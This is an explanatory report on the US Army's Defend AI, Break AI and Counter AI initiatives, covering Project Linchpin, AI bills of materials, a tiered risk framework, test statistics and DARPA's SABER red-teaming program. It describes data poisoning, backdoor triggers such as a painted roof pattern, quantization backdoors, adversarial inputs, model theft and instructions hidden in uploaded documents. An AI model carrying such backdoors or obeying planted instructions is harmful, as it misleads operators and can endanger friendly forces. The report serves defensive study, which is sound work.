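# The US Army's Break AI, Counter AI and Defend AI initiatives

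## The Army's 100-day and 500-day AI plans

Defend AI, Break AI and Counter AI are three initiatives that the US Army's acquisition office announced in 2024 to make artificial intelligence secure and reliable enough for military use. Defend AI covers how to vet models from outside suppliers and how heavily to protect each one. Break AI covers testing, especially of models whose behaviour nobody can predict. Counter AI covers adversaries, who may attack the Army's AI or use their own AI against the Army. Officials usually wrote the names as hashtags and said ChatGPT had suggested "#DefendAI".

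All three initiatives belong to an AI Implementation Plan that the office announced in March 2024, with a 100-day stage followed by a 500-day stage. Most public information about the plan comes from officials' remarks at conferences and to reporters, and these accounts sometimes disagree, even on dates.

### Why the Army wanted commercial models

The office of the Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology, or ASA(ALT), buys the Army's equipment and software. Doug Bush led it as the Army's acquisition chief in 2024, but his principal deputy, Young Bang, was mainly responsible for the AI plan. Bang was a West Point graduate and former Army captain who had spent much of his career in technology and consulting firms. In *Congratulations to Our New PDASA*, Bush (2022) had assigned Bang to improve how the Army buys and updates software, uses data and develops AI.

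Bang's chief aide for software was Jennifer Swanson, Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Army for Data, Engineering and Software, or DASA(DES). She took up that post in May 2022. Before that, according to her U.S. Army biography, she ran a software engineering centre with about 3,000 people and an annual budget of more than $700 million. Her office wrote the framework at the centre of Defend AI.

At a press roundtable on 22 April 2024, covered in AFCEA's *Army Officials Plan to Reduce Cyber Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Bang argued for buying models because the Army would not develop or train them better than industry, which did this "extremely well". He said the Army wanted to adopt industry's models rather than compete with the companies that produced them. A month later he told an audience full of contractors, "we're going to adopt what you have."

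Bang acknowledged a drawback of buying models from companies. The Army can more easily keep corrupted data and hidden malicious behaviour out of a model if it develops the model in an environment it controls. With a company's finished model, the Army may not know what data went into it or who handled that data, so it has to inspect and test the model to get the assurance it would have had from doing the work itself. If that takes too long, the Army loses much of the advantage of buying.

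Even if industry builds better models than the Army could, those models may need a good deal of work before they suit a battlefield. Officials gave the example of an image model that had learned from flawless 4K video, when the Army needed it to read satellite pictures through patchy cloud, according to Federal News Network's *Army using 'sprints' to find stumbling blocks for AI in acquisition programs*. Bharat Patel, who led the Army's main AI project, told reporters that a model for Europe would not work unaltered in the Indo-Pacific, because even the trees are different. Breaking Defense's *'AI-BOM' bombs* reported that Bang accepted the Army might have to do extra training on military data that companies cannot see.

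### The attacks and the tests

In 2024 Bang repeatedly warned of poisoned data sets, trojans and "adversarial attacks". Swanson's office added the theft of models. These terms have fairly settled meanings, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, includes a glossary of them.

In **data poisoning**, an attacker corrupts part of a model's training data so that the trained model gives wrong outputs. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* gives the example of a target-recognition system that learned from corrupted images and could mistake friendly forces for the enemy. *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) describes a case where such an error would be especially hard to catch. The enemy jams a semi-autonomous attack drone's communications as it approaches enemy lines, and the drone must then navigate,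 identify targets and decide when to engage using its own data.

**A trojan, or backdoor,** is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A surveillance drone's model might find tanks reliably in every trial yet miss any tank with a particular pattern painted on its roof. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would notice something wrong. Georgia Tech researchers who study drone crash investigation describe the same threat, in which an attacker embeds triggers during training that cause failures under specific conditions.

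Trojans often enter models through poisoned data. Developers train and retrain models on data of unknown origin, as the U.S. Army's *DoD 24.4 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Annual Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2024) noted, which leaves the models open to attack even if nobody breaches a secure military network. A controlled environment therefore offers less protection if the data entering it is already poisoned.

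**Adversarial examples** are inputs made to deceive a model without tampering with its training. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used this method against drones' autonomous target tracking, as Military.com reported in *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026). The manipulated signal can be barely noticeable to a human observer.

**Model theft** means extracting a model's design or its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. In AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*, Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point gave the example of an enemy who shoots down a drone with a model on board and tries to reverse-engineer the model. The loss would go beyond one drone, because anyone with a copy of a model can take their time looking for its weaknesses.

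In March 2025 DARPA (2025), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told prospective contractors that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI "in operational settings". In the same month Vassilev and colleagues wrote that such attacks did work under real-world conditions. The two statements are compatible because they concern different systems. NIST's examples include self-driving cars that swerved into the oncoming lane and stop signs that a model read as speed limits, whereas DARPA had battlefield systems in mind. In Breaking Defense's *'Poisoned' data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, Swanson said she did not think the Army's data was poisoned yet, but she expected a near-peer adversary to try. She worried more about the algorithms that inform battlefield decisions than about chatbots. The plan was thus largely a precaution, which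 seems reasonable, particularly as a well-made trojan would leave little evidence until someone used it.

Three testing terms recur in the officials' remarks:

- **Test and evaluation** means measuring how a system performs, in the laboratory and in field conditions, before and after the Army issues it.
- **Verification and validation** is a pair of checks. Verification asks whether the system meets its specification, and validation asks whether it does the job its users need. A model that recognises vehicles by day exactly as specified would pass verification and fail validation in a unit that fights at night.
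- **Red teaming** is testing in which experts act as the adversary and look for ways to make the system fail.

A model with a trojan can get a perfect score on every ordinary test if the trigger never occurs in the test data, which is one reason the Army also needed red teaming. Bastian said in 2024 that comprehensive assessments of this sort, and people with the training and tools to do them, did "not yet exist at scale".

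### From 100 days to 500 days

The 100-day stage began in March 2024. Bang's office organised it as three "sprints", short periods of work with their own goals and deadlines, across five areas of effort. Other parts of the Defense Department were already looking for good uses of AI and writing rules for its responsible use. Bang wanted to use the 100 days to find out what would stop an Army program from adopting a model even when the use was clear and the rules were in place. The obstacle he talked about most was the risk in third-party models, those built by a company or other outside party.

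He acted on it before the sprints ended. At the April roundtable he described a layered framework for reducing AI risk and promised to find a better name for it. On 22 May 2024 he and Swanson presented it as Defend AI at a conference in Washington, according to Breaking Defense's *DefendAI* (2024). A later article from the same outlet dates the announcement to June, but the May report is more reliable because it covered the event as it happened.

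The 100-day sprint ended in June. According to MeriTalk, the Army used it to identify the conditions it needed to adopt AI and to shape the rest of the plan. The sprints had shown that the security of AI systems was one of the main problems, so the Army continued Defend AI in the 500-day stage and, on 31 July, asked industry to comment on a first version of the framework. Bang's office also drew on the results to add two objectives to that stage, Break AI and Counter AI. Breaking Defense's *Break and counter* (2024) and Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI* both reported that Bang and Swanson introduced them on 21 August 2024 at TechNet Augusta, a military technology conference in Georgia.

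The exact start date of the 500 days is unclear. Breaking Defense's *Army plans for faster AI adoption, for defense too* (2024) described the stage as ongoing in mid-August, a week before TechNet Augusta, while Federal News Network wrote after the conference as though it had not yet started. If the 500 days began on 1 July 2024, they would end on 13 November 2025; if they began on 21 August, they would end on 3 January 2026.

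The purpose of the 500-day plan is also unclear, because sources describe it differently. In *Army "100-Day" Plan to Harden AI Against Enemy Attacks* (Osborn, 2024), Bang said that the 100-day plan set the conditions and that the 500-day effort would "operationalize" them, which suggests it would produce working tools and procedures. Federal News Network called it 500 days of planning work. Breaking Defense wrote that it focused on finding gaps in what industry could offer, and Swanson said her side was still working out which programs might award contracts. These accounts imply different results at the end of 17 months, so an outsider would have to choose among them before judging the plan by its own targets.

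### Project Linchpin, the intended user

The results of the 500-day plan were to feed into Project Linchpin, the Army's pipeline for acquiring, testing and delivering AI models. Linchpin predated the plan and came from a different part of the acquisition system, the program office for intelligence, electronic warfare and sensors. Col. Chris Anderson was its project manager in 2024, and Patel led the work.

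Linchpin grew out of a requirement for TITAN, a ground station that gathers data from sensors in space, in the air and on the ground and helps commanders find targets. TITAN was required to use AI to reduce the burden on analysts, but Anderson, who was in charge of it, had no mechanism for buying any. Other programs in the same office had similar requirements. Patel had been the Army's technical lead on Project Maven, the Pentagon effort that began in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, and he knew how many tools and companies such work involved. He told DefenseScoop that it was "pretty much unaffordable" for every program manager to build a separate pipeline (*Project Linchpin aims to set Army on sustainable path*, 2023). He made the case to his superiors in August 2022, and by October the Army had announced the project.

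Patel and Anderson set out the pipeline's steps for industry in *Project Linchpin*. Staff collect and label sensor data, developers train a model on it, testers verify and validate the model and check it for trojans, and the Army then installs it in a ground station, vehicle or aircraft. Data from operations returns to the start of the pipeline because models drift, meaning that their performance falls as new kinds of data appear in the field, and they then need retraining. A shared pipeline also lets the Army reuse models. Patel gave the example of a model for radar images that his team could develop for TITAN and then adjust for an aircraft without searching for a supplier again.

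Army leaders did not intend to keep any one model for long. In AFCEA's *Project Linchpin Aims to Be the Keystone for Army Artificial Intelligence*, Alex Miller, an adviser to the Army's vice chief of staff, called models "disposable" and spoke of wanting to "rip and replace" them. This keeps suppliers in competition but requires more vetting, since each new outside model may carry a trojan or fail in the wrong theatre. Linchpin could therefore hardly work without a quick, repeatable way to check models. Bastian's team at the Army Cyber Institute had begun to help with this in 2024, under the 100-day and 500-day plan, by looking for ways to quantify the security risks of an AI system.

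Officials often called Linchpin the Army's first AI program of record, an acquisition effort with its own approved requirement and budget line. In 2024 that was still a goal. The Army's fiscal 2024 budget documents mentioned Linchpin only as part of TITAN, and in May the notice for Patel's talk *The Digital Ecosystem and Project Linchpin* (2024) described it as a "pre-program activity". Anderson expected formal status by fiscal 2026. He wanted it because he had seen good ideas win early money and support before people rotated out and priorities changed. "If it's not a program of record, it tends to go away," he said in Defense One's *Inside the US Army's Plan To Simplify AI For Intel Systems* (2023). Defend AI, Break AI and Counter AI faced the same risk, and their results were supposed to become a lasting part of Linchpin.

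## Defend AI: matching safeguards to risk in third-party models

Bang first proposed to address the risk in third-party models by making suppliers disclose what had gone into them. His 2023 proposal, an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), would extend the existing practice of software companies listing a program's components so that buyers can look for weak points. That August he called AI-BOMs "critical for us", Demarest reported in *US Army seeks industry input on AI bill of materials* (2023). By April 2024 he had dropped the idea, and Defend AI grew out of the approach he chose instead.

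### The AI bill of materials

On 30 October 2023, Project Linchpin's program office asked industry how to produce an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) and what one would cost. According to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out on AI BOM concept for Project Linchpin*, a supplier would provide at least a software bill of materials for the components it had used to build and check the model, details of the model itself, and a history of the data. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* lists the model details as its architecture, training data, intended use and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training).

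Companies worried about their intellectual property. The law firm Wiley, in *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials*, wrote that suppliers would have to hand over their data and algorithms, which the Army could reverse-engineer or a competitor could obtain. The October request described something narrower, but a rival could still learn a lot from a model's architecture, settings and data history. Bang promised companies that "we're not going to reverse engineer it to put you out of business", but that didn't address leaks, which nobody can rule out. He had anticipated the companies' objection. Demarest and Breaking Defense's *The Army wants to use AI BOMs to 'catch up' to China* (2023) both quote him as saying that companies might call the list "basically RIP", though he may well have said "our IP".

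Trail of Bits, a security company, supported AI-BOMs in its answer to the October request but did not think they would be enough. In *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, Brown, Travers and Khlaaf gave examples of attacks that an AI-BOM would miss. An attacker can poison a model by controlling the order in which it receives its training data, even if the data are sound. Backdoors can also enter during quantization, when engineers store a model's parameters less precisely so that it can run on smaller hardware, such as a drone's onboard computer. A supplier may also have little to list if its product only sends queries to another company's model.

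Brown and his co-authors recommended a longer list that would include the labelling method, every change to the data, and the hardware. They wanted technical checks as well, such as having developers sign data and models cryptographically so that a buyer would notice any later change. They also recommended a database of AI-specific weaknesses, like the public catalogue security teams use for ordinary software, because existing databases mostly collected incidents and had no strict definition of a vulnerability.

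Trail of Bits thought it prohibitively expensive to compile an AI-BOM by hand for anything but a trivial system. Tools to automate the work would cost $2 million to $4 million to develop, and the database would cost about the same. Those are small sums for the Pentagon, but Trail of Bits also warned that practical tools for tracing the origin of data were "still years away". Suppliers therefore had practical as well as commercial reasons to object.

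On 22 April 2024, Bang told reporters he had changed his mind. The Army would ask only for a summary card, which he compared to a baseball card with "certain stats about the algorithm" and its intended use, according to DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin* (2024). To make up for the missing detail, the Army would do more of its own testing and retraining in an environment it controlled. Breaking Defense later described the move away from AI-BOMs as important context for Defend AI.

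### What disclosure and testing can each find

If researchers discovered that someone had poisoned a popular public image dataset, the Army could use AI-BOMs to quickly look up which of its models were trained on it. If it had only baseball cards, it would probably have to ask every supplier or retest every model. But an AI-BOM's accuracy depends on the supplier's knowledge and honesty, and many suppliers build on another company's model without having seen its training data.

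Testing does not depend on the supplier's word, and it can expose faults the supplier never knew about, such as poor performance through cloud. But it can miss faults that the test images don't trigger. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen images, its error rate on images of that kind is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The model could still contain a trojan whose trigger appears in none of those images. Testers can search for such triggers, but in December 2024 Swanson still described ASA(ALT) as committed to "exploring" the detection of backdoors before deployment.

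The Army thus gave up information that better testing could not fully replace, although it may have had little choice if suppliers would not provide it. Others have kept working on AI-BOMs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) said discussion of them was accelerating among standards bodies, government agencies and security specialists. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, recommended an AI-BOM standard for the whole department.

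### How the framework works

Defend AI uses the AI Layered Defense Framework to decide how much protection each AI system needs. *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* (Volkwine, 2024) reports that Bang's team had prepared an initial version by June 2024. Officials described parts of the framework separately, but together their accounts form a sequence of four steps.

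First, the program manager classifies the system by its use and what could happen if it failed. The version that Bang and Swanson presented in May 2024 had three tiers, according to Breaking Defense.

| Tier | Systems | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Weapons and tactical systems, where an error could cost lives | Highly specific measures for the particular use |
| Medium risk | Business systems, such as accounting and personnel, and external-facing systems, such as public websites | Reusable measures that work across several similar systems |
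| Low risk | Systems isolated from wider networks, or inward-facing ones that only Defense Department staff use | "Light touch" measures already present in Project Linchpin's platform |

These categories overlap. A personnel system that only Army staff can use is both a business system and an inward-facing one, so it could be medium or low risk. A model that selects a drone's targets may be isolated from every network. The classification only makes sense if possible harm takes priority over network connection, as the Army presumably intended.

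Swanson gave different criteria in December 2024. Layer 1 is for tools of broad value that could do little harm if an enemy compromised them, such as a navigation app used to find lunch. Layer 2 is for software with strategic value to a smaller number of users. Layer 3 is for models that "cannot be compromised", which get state-of-the-art defences. Every AI system gets the basic safeguards, and more critical systems get additional ones. It is less clear why the number of users should matter, because a widely used personnel system could do a great deal of damage if compromised.

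The accounts also order the levels differently. In May the Army drew an upside-down pyramid with weapons at the top. In August Bang told an audience that the Army could accept more risk at the top of the pyramid and wanted less risk and more controls further down, according to Federal News Network. That would seem to put weapons at the bottom. Swanson then numbered the layers from 1 for the least protected to 3 for the most. All three accounts describe three levels, with more and stronger safeguards for systems whose failure would have more serious consequences.

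The second step is to identify the risks the system faces because it uses AI. Swanson's office was compiling a library of these under four headings: the training data, the system itself, its use, and the interaction between people and the system. Swanson defined risk as the possibility of failing to achieve the Army's objectives, and wrote that the Army had to tolerate some potential for harm or injury. That is normal for an army, but it is hard to reconcile with the May tiers, which used loss of life to decide what counted as high risk, because a model could help a unit complete its mission and still endanger civilians.

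Next, the program manager chooses safeguards from the library. Swanson recommended using the fewest that would reduce the risk to a reasonable level, because each one takes money and time. She compared this to choosing locks, since a bank vault needs an expensive lock and a child's piggy bank does not.

Finally, someone has to accept or reject the remaining risk. Bang wanted "commanders and people" to make that decision. He told a conference in October 2024 that the framework should let the Army approve a model for a business system or a weapon, according to MeriTalk. Swanson wrote that program managers would assess their own systems. Program managers buy and develop systems, while commanders use them, and it is unclear from public accounts who would make the final decision.

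### Version one and its missing list of controls

The Army issued a request for information on 31 July 2024 and gave industry until the end of August to comment on the first version. Bang said his team had identified about 30 types of risk or attack and about 60 types of control. One risk may have several controls, and one control may reduce several risks. He wanted companies to point out gaps. Swanson told Breaking Defense that she also wanted to avoid "asking industry to do things that aren't achievable", a sensible worry after the AI-BOM. The Army planned to use the replies to write requirements for later competitions and awards.

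Potomac Officers Club's *Army to Solicit Industry Feedback on Layered Defense Framework for AI* (2024) mentioned two more requests planned for that summer, one about tools and one about the framework itself. Swanson had also promised to send out new versions as the work evolved. She was following the example of the Army's data architecture, which took almost 18 months of revisions to reach version 1.0. At the same pace, the framework would have reached version 1.0 around the end of January 2026, slightly after the latest likely end of the 500-day plan.

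No later version appears to be public, nor does the text of the July request or the list of controls. Swanson's article refers readers to a page on the Army's website and to an internal playbook site that requires a military access card, so a fuller version may exist there. In April 2026 Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, told reporters that the Army was in "the very nascent stage" of working out how to defend its own AI, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). His remark suggests that the Army did not yet have a mature framework in general use, but the evidence is indirect because he does not work for ASA(ALT) and was speaking after an exercise about cyberattacks.

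### An illustration with two models

The Army has not published its list of safeguards, so the safeguards in the following example are hypothetical. Suppose the Army buys a chatbot that answers clerks' questions about soldiers' records and a model that recognises vehicles for an attack drone.

The chatbot is a business system, so its program manager puts it in the medium tier. The main risks are that it gives a clerk private information about the wrong soldier, that instructions hidden in an uploaded document change its behaviour, and that it makes up an answer about somebody's pay. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) advises treating any model that has changed after exposure to sensitive information as sensitive itself, because a user may be able to extract that information with the right questions. The program manager therefore keeps the model fixed, so that it doesn't learn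 from the records, and lets it retrieve only those the clerk already has permission to see. The chatbot cannot change a record without a clerk's approval. Other office chatbots could use the same measures. The manager accepts that some answers will still be wrong, because clerks can check them against the record.

The drone's model belongs in the high tier because it may contain a trojan from its training data, an enemy may disguise vehicles to deceive it, and an enemy may capture the drone with the model on board. The program manager has the model retrained on images the Army collected, hires a red team to try patterns and disguises on real vehicles, and encrypts the parameters. The drone also attacks only if a second sensor confirms the target. Much of this work would have to be repeated for a different drone or theatre. The red team cannot try every pattern, so some risk remains. A commander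 might accept that risk against an isolated enemy column but refuse it where friendly vehicles are nearby.

### Where the framework could fail

A program manager who rates a system as high risk adds cost and delay to their own program. They may also underestimate the risk in good faith, since Swanson wrote that checking huge data sets and complex networks takes "a high level of expertise and maybe even new technologies". Suppliers have a similar conflict of interest. Bang said the Army would ask them to help gauge the risk levels of their own software, according to Defense One's *Army to seek industry help on AI* (2024).

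On the other hand, the program manager usually knows the system best, and a central office that assessed everything would soon have a backlog. Self-assessment seems acceptable if somebody independent checks the result. The Pentagon already has an authorizing official who could do this, since that official decides whether a system may operate on military networks. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) lets program staff adapt the standard controls but requires them to record any departures for this official to judge. Linking the framework to that process would solve much of the problem, but the officials' public descriptions do not mention a link.

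Reuse is a harder problem because the risk depends on the use as well as on the model. A depot might adopt a model to sort photographs of spare parts after only light checks, and another unit might later adapt it to identify enemy vehicles. The model may still carry the Army's approval, even though nobody has tested it for trojans that an enemy would want to plant. Linchpin makes this more likely because it encourages programs to share models. A low-risk system can also become dangerous without being transferred if another program starts feeding its output into a targeting tool.

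The obvious remedy is to reclassify the system whenever its use changes. The Department of Defense recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least at every re-authorization to see whether it belongs in a different category, which could be too late if the new use begins between re-authorizations. The Army already has some protection because, as Courtney notes, approval on its office network does not automatically extend to devices in the field. Each setting needs a separate assessment. He considers these assessments a burden, and they are for a program in a hurry, but they would also stop the spare-parts model from reaching a drone unexamined.

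Bang hoped to avoid the delay through automation. "The intent is to automate all this," he said in May 2024, and the Army was already seeking automated risk-management tools through one of its prize competitions for small firms. Software can verify a digital signature, look up components with known flaws, or run thousands of standard attacks every time a supplier updates a model. It has more trouble with flaws that nobody has catalogued, which is why Brown and his co-authors called for a database of AI weaknesses. Keller reported in *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* that the Army was still inviting research on how to accept AI software that it cannot trace from requirements to code to function.

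Automation therefore looks most promising for the low and medium tiers, where many systems can share the same checks. The high tier needs measures specific to one use, which are the hardest to automate. But pressure for speed has grown. Courtney reports that a January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary of War called for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, while the services routinely needed three to six months or more to authorize one. If the Army meets such a deadline for weapons by running only the checks it can automate, it will remove the distinction between tiers that the framework was meant to establish.

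### Comparison with SAFE-AI

SAFE-AI, which MITRE published in April 2025, gives some idea of what a public list of controls could look like. MITRE is a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. Kressel and colleagues matched the attacks on AI in MITRE's catalogue to security controls from a standard NIST list that federal agencies already used. They divided a system into its operating environment, software platform, model and data, and required safeguards against each risk in at least one of these. They also listed the residual risks and wrote interview questions that assessors can use to find out what a program manager has overlooked.

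The Army's scheme is broader in that two of Swanson's headings, the use of a system and its interaction with people, have no obvious counterpart among MITRE's four parts. The Army's scheme also gives more attention to sorting systems by consequence, a step that SAFE-AI leaves to existing federal procedures. The two could be combined, using the Army's tiers to decide how much protection a system needs and MITRE's tables to identify possible controls.

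Army program managers no longer have to wait for the Army's own list, because the Department of Defense's July 2025 guide covers AI systems across the department and includes tables that match threats at each stage of a system's life to recommended controls. That may be why no second version of the Army's framework has appeared in public, though this is only a guess.

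## Break AI and Counter AI: testing models and preparing for enemy AI

After Bang gave up on AI bills of materials, the Army had to rely more on its own tests, which he intended Break AI to improve. He introduced the initiative in August 2024 largely as a problem he could not yet solve. Federal News Network reported that he asked how the Army could test a system without knowing "what the behaviors are going to be" and said that its methods for deterministic models would not work.

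### Why ordinary software tests do not suit AI

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, and it follows rules that programmers wrote. If the Army's pay software raises an allowance after two years of service, a tester can work out the correct payment for any date and try the days just before and after the change. The tester can then reasonably assume that other dates work too, because the same code handles them. A model that recognises tanks has no such readable rule. It may identify a tank from 500 metres and 700 metres but miss it from 600, so testers have to try many examples and estimate how often it fails.

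In October 2024 Bang told a conference that software is deterministic while algorithms are "probabilistic", according to MeriTalk. This is slightly imprecise, since many image models always give the same answer for the same image. The difficulty is that nobody can tell what a model will do with a new image without running it.

Bang expected testing to get harder as industry moved towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like abilities across many tasks. The recognition models the Army wanted for drones were already hard to test. AGI would add another difficulty because a general system might do something its testers had not anticipated, whereas a tank detector can give only a known set of answers.

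Breaking Defense reported that officials described Break AI's work as test and evaluation, along with verification and validation, and asked industry for tools and feedback. Neither Bang nor Swanson used the term "red teaming" in their reported remarks on the initiative. Bastian had used it earlier in 2024 when discussing Project Linchpin, before Break AI had a name. Calling Break AI a red-teaming initiative is therefore an interpretation, though a natural one given its name and one that the arithmetic of testing supports.

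### What a clean test record can show

Swanson said Break AI was meant to make the Army "totally confident" that the models it gave soldiers would produce the right answer. No finite number of tests can justify total confidence, but testers can calculate how much confidence a given number of tests supports.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

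(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely. The table shows how many clean runs the Army would need for different failure rates, and how long they would take at a hypothetical 20 field trials a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
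|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | Just over 4 years |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to show that a model meets the 1-in-1,000 standard from 3,000 to about 4,750. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, well within the standard, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. A model that just meets the standard would still make about five mistakes a day if it examined 5,000 objects daily.

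Testing a model on images costs much less than testing it in flight, but testers can easily overcount their trials. At 30 frames a second, 100 seconds of video contains 3,000 frames. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the next one too. If the whole video shows one field, the model's success is closer to one successful trial than to 3,000.

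The bound also applies only to the version of the model that the Army tested. Linchpin's leaders wanted to retrain and replace models often, and strictly speaking, each new version would need its own 3,000 runs. This is a strong argument for the automated tools that Bang wanted from industry. Simulation could provide the runs quickly, but runs without a failure would then show only that the model works in the simulator.

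Swanson was speaking informally, and "totally confident" may have been only an aspiration. A testable requirement would specify a maximum failure rate, a level of confidence and the conditions in which both apply.

### Changed conditions and chosen inputs

The calculation is valid only if the test examples resemble those the model will process in the field. For example, a model might process 3,000 test images, none taken in snow, without an error. If the Army then uses it where a fifth of the images contain snow, and it gets one in ten of those wrong, its overall failure rate will be at least 2%, or 20 times the bound.

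They can reduce this problem by collecting images in snow. An enemy who chooses the inputs is harder to deal with. Researchers have put a lot of work into making models robust to natural changes in conditions, according to DARPA's *SABER*, but others showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate the model.

A trojan's trigger could be a painted pattern that appears in one in a million ordinary images. A random test of 3,000 images would have a 0.3% chance of including it, and the Army would need about 3 million images for a 95% chance. The measured failure rate would be accurate as long as nobody tried to cause failures, but if the enemy painted the pattern on every tank, the model would miss nearly all of them.

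The Army therefore needs red teams to search for such patterns deliberately and continually, because real attackers adapt their methods to particular targets and defences. NIST recommends competitions in which people attack real models and defences, since fixed tests become outdated.

If a red team finds no failures, the model may be sound, or the team may have lacked time, skill or access to the model. The Army therefore cannot infer a failure rate from that result. It needs random sampling to estimate how often a model fails by accident, and red teaming to find out how hard it is to cause a failure deliberately.

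Red teams can also test too narrowly. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming began as a military exercise in critical thinking but, for generative AI, has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. They want teams to examine whole systems as well, including how models, users and their surroundings affect one another. For an attack drone, this would include checking whether an operator would notice a wrong target in time to stop the strike.

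### The Army Cyber Institute and PROTECT

Bastian's group at the Army Cyber Institute did the technical work most clearly tied to the Army's plan. AFCEA reported that the group helped red-team TITAN's data and AI before it began advising Linchpin in 2024. The institute gets most of its money from research organisations elsewhere in the Army and the Defense Department, so its work is not evidence that ASA(ALT) was paying for Break AI.

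The group's advice to Linchpin drew on PROTECT, the Platform for Robustness and Operational Testing to Enhance Cybersecurity Technology, which the group was developing for an Army research centre. PROTECT runs simulated attacks on a model and data submitted by a user, then produces a report on the weaknesses and security risks. Linchpin could use a tool like this to automate part of the vetting of each new model.

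The Threat Systems Management Office normally did the Army's red teaming, but Bastian said it had never done so "from a counter-AI perspective". He estimated that the necessary capabilities could take another couple of years to develop, though he said "it depends". Some of the work was done, he said, but the Army still had to train test engineers and give them easy-to-use tools.

His estimate of about mid-2026 now looks optimistic. Keller reported that in March 2026 the Army was still asking industry for ways to assure AI and protect it from poisoned data. Bastian's group had also been working out how to red-team the Army's next command-and-control system, and he said suitable exercises and playbooks for it didn't really exist. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), soldiers were using that system in staged combat at Fort Irwin, California, by August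 2026, while the Army was still trying to prove it could secure the system as fast as it introduced it.

### SABER: red teaming in the field

Bastian had moved to DARPA by March 2025, when the agency launched Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a program he managed. SABER is separate from the Army's 500-day plan but addresses much of the same problem. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. Such attacks might be much less effective against a moving vehicle in bad light.

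SABER aims to build a model AI red team that tests existing systems in realistic settings. The team can combine physical objects, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model," and he wanted the team to consider everything around the model, including sensors, data feeds and terrain.

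The 24-month schedule has four months of preparation, two nine-month exercises and a short final stage for writing up the lessons. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise includes four experiments, and the red team has to improve from one to the next.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gave contractors a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

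*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

For the ground vehicle, *P* is its average speed under attack divided by its normal average speed. If an attack cuts the speed from 20 km/h to 8 km/h, *P* is 0.4. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each adjusted to a common scale, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that add up to one. A quick, cheap and damaging attack therefore gets a high score. The goal for the last experiment is a score 40% above the baseline, which requires reducing the sum in the brackets by about 29%.

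Time and cost are useful additions, because a commander should worry more about an attack that any unit could prepare overnight than about one that takes a laboratory six months. But *R* depends on the attackers' skill, so it rises when the red team improves, even if the vehicle is no more vulnerable. The Army would still have to decide what score makes a vehicle too risky to use.

SABER also leaves two large gaps. The program assesses weaknesses but does not develop defences, although the red team will pass on what it learns, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It also excludes large language models and focuses on the smaller models that drones and vehicles use to recognise what is around them. This focus is sensible for a battlefield program, since Bastian thought industry was neglecting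 such models, but it does little to answer Bang's question about AGI.

The gap has become more important as the Army adopts AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a planned group of agents that would defend the Army's networks automatically. An Army official asked for help making sure they did not "increase our attack surface", since an enemy could attack the agents. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks that focuses on agents, which may give testers a common starting point.

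The latest public news of SABER concerns contracts. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year award of $4 million in May. No exercise results appear to be public. It may be too early for results, since the first exercise would not end until about March 2027 if the 24 months began with BAE's contract. Later results may not be made public either, because the program is classified Secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

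### The two aims of Counter AI

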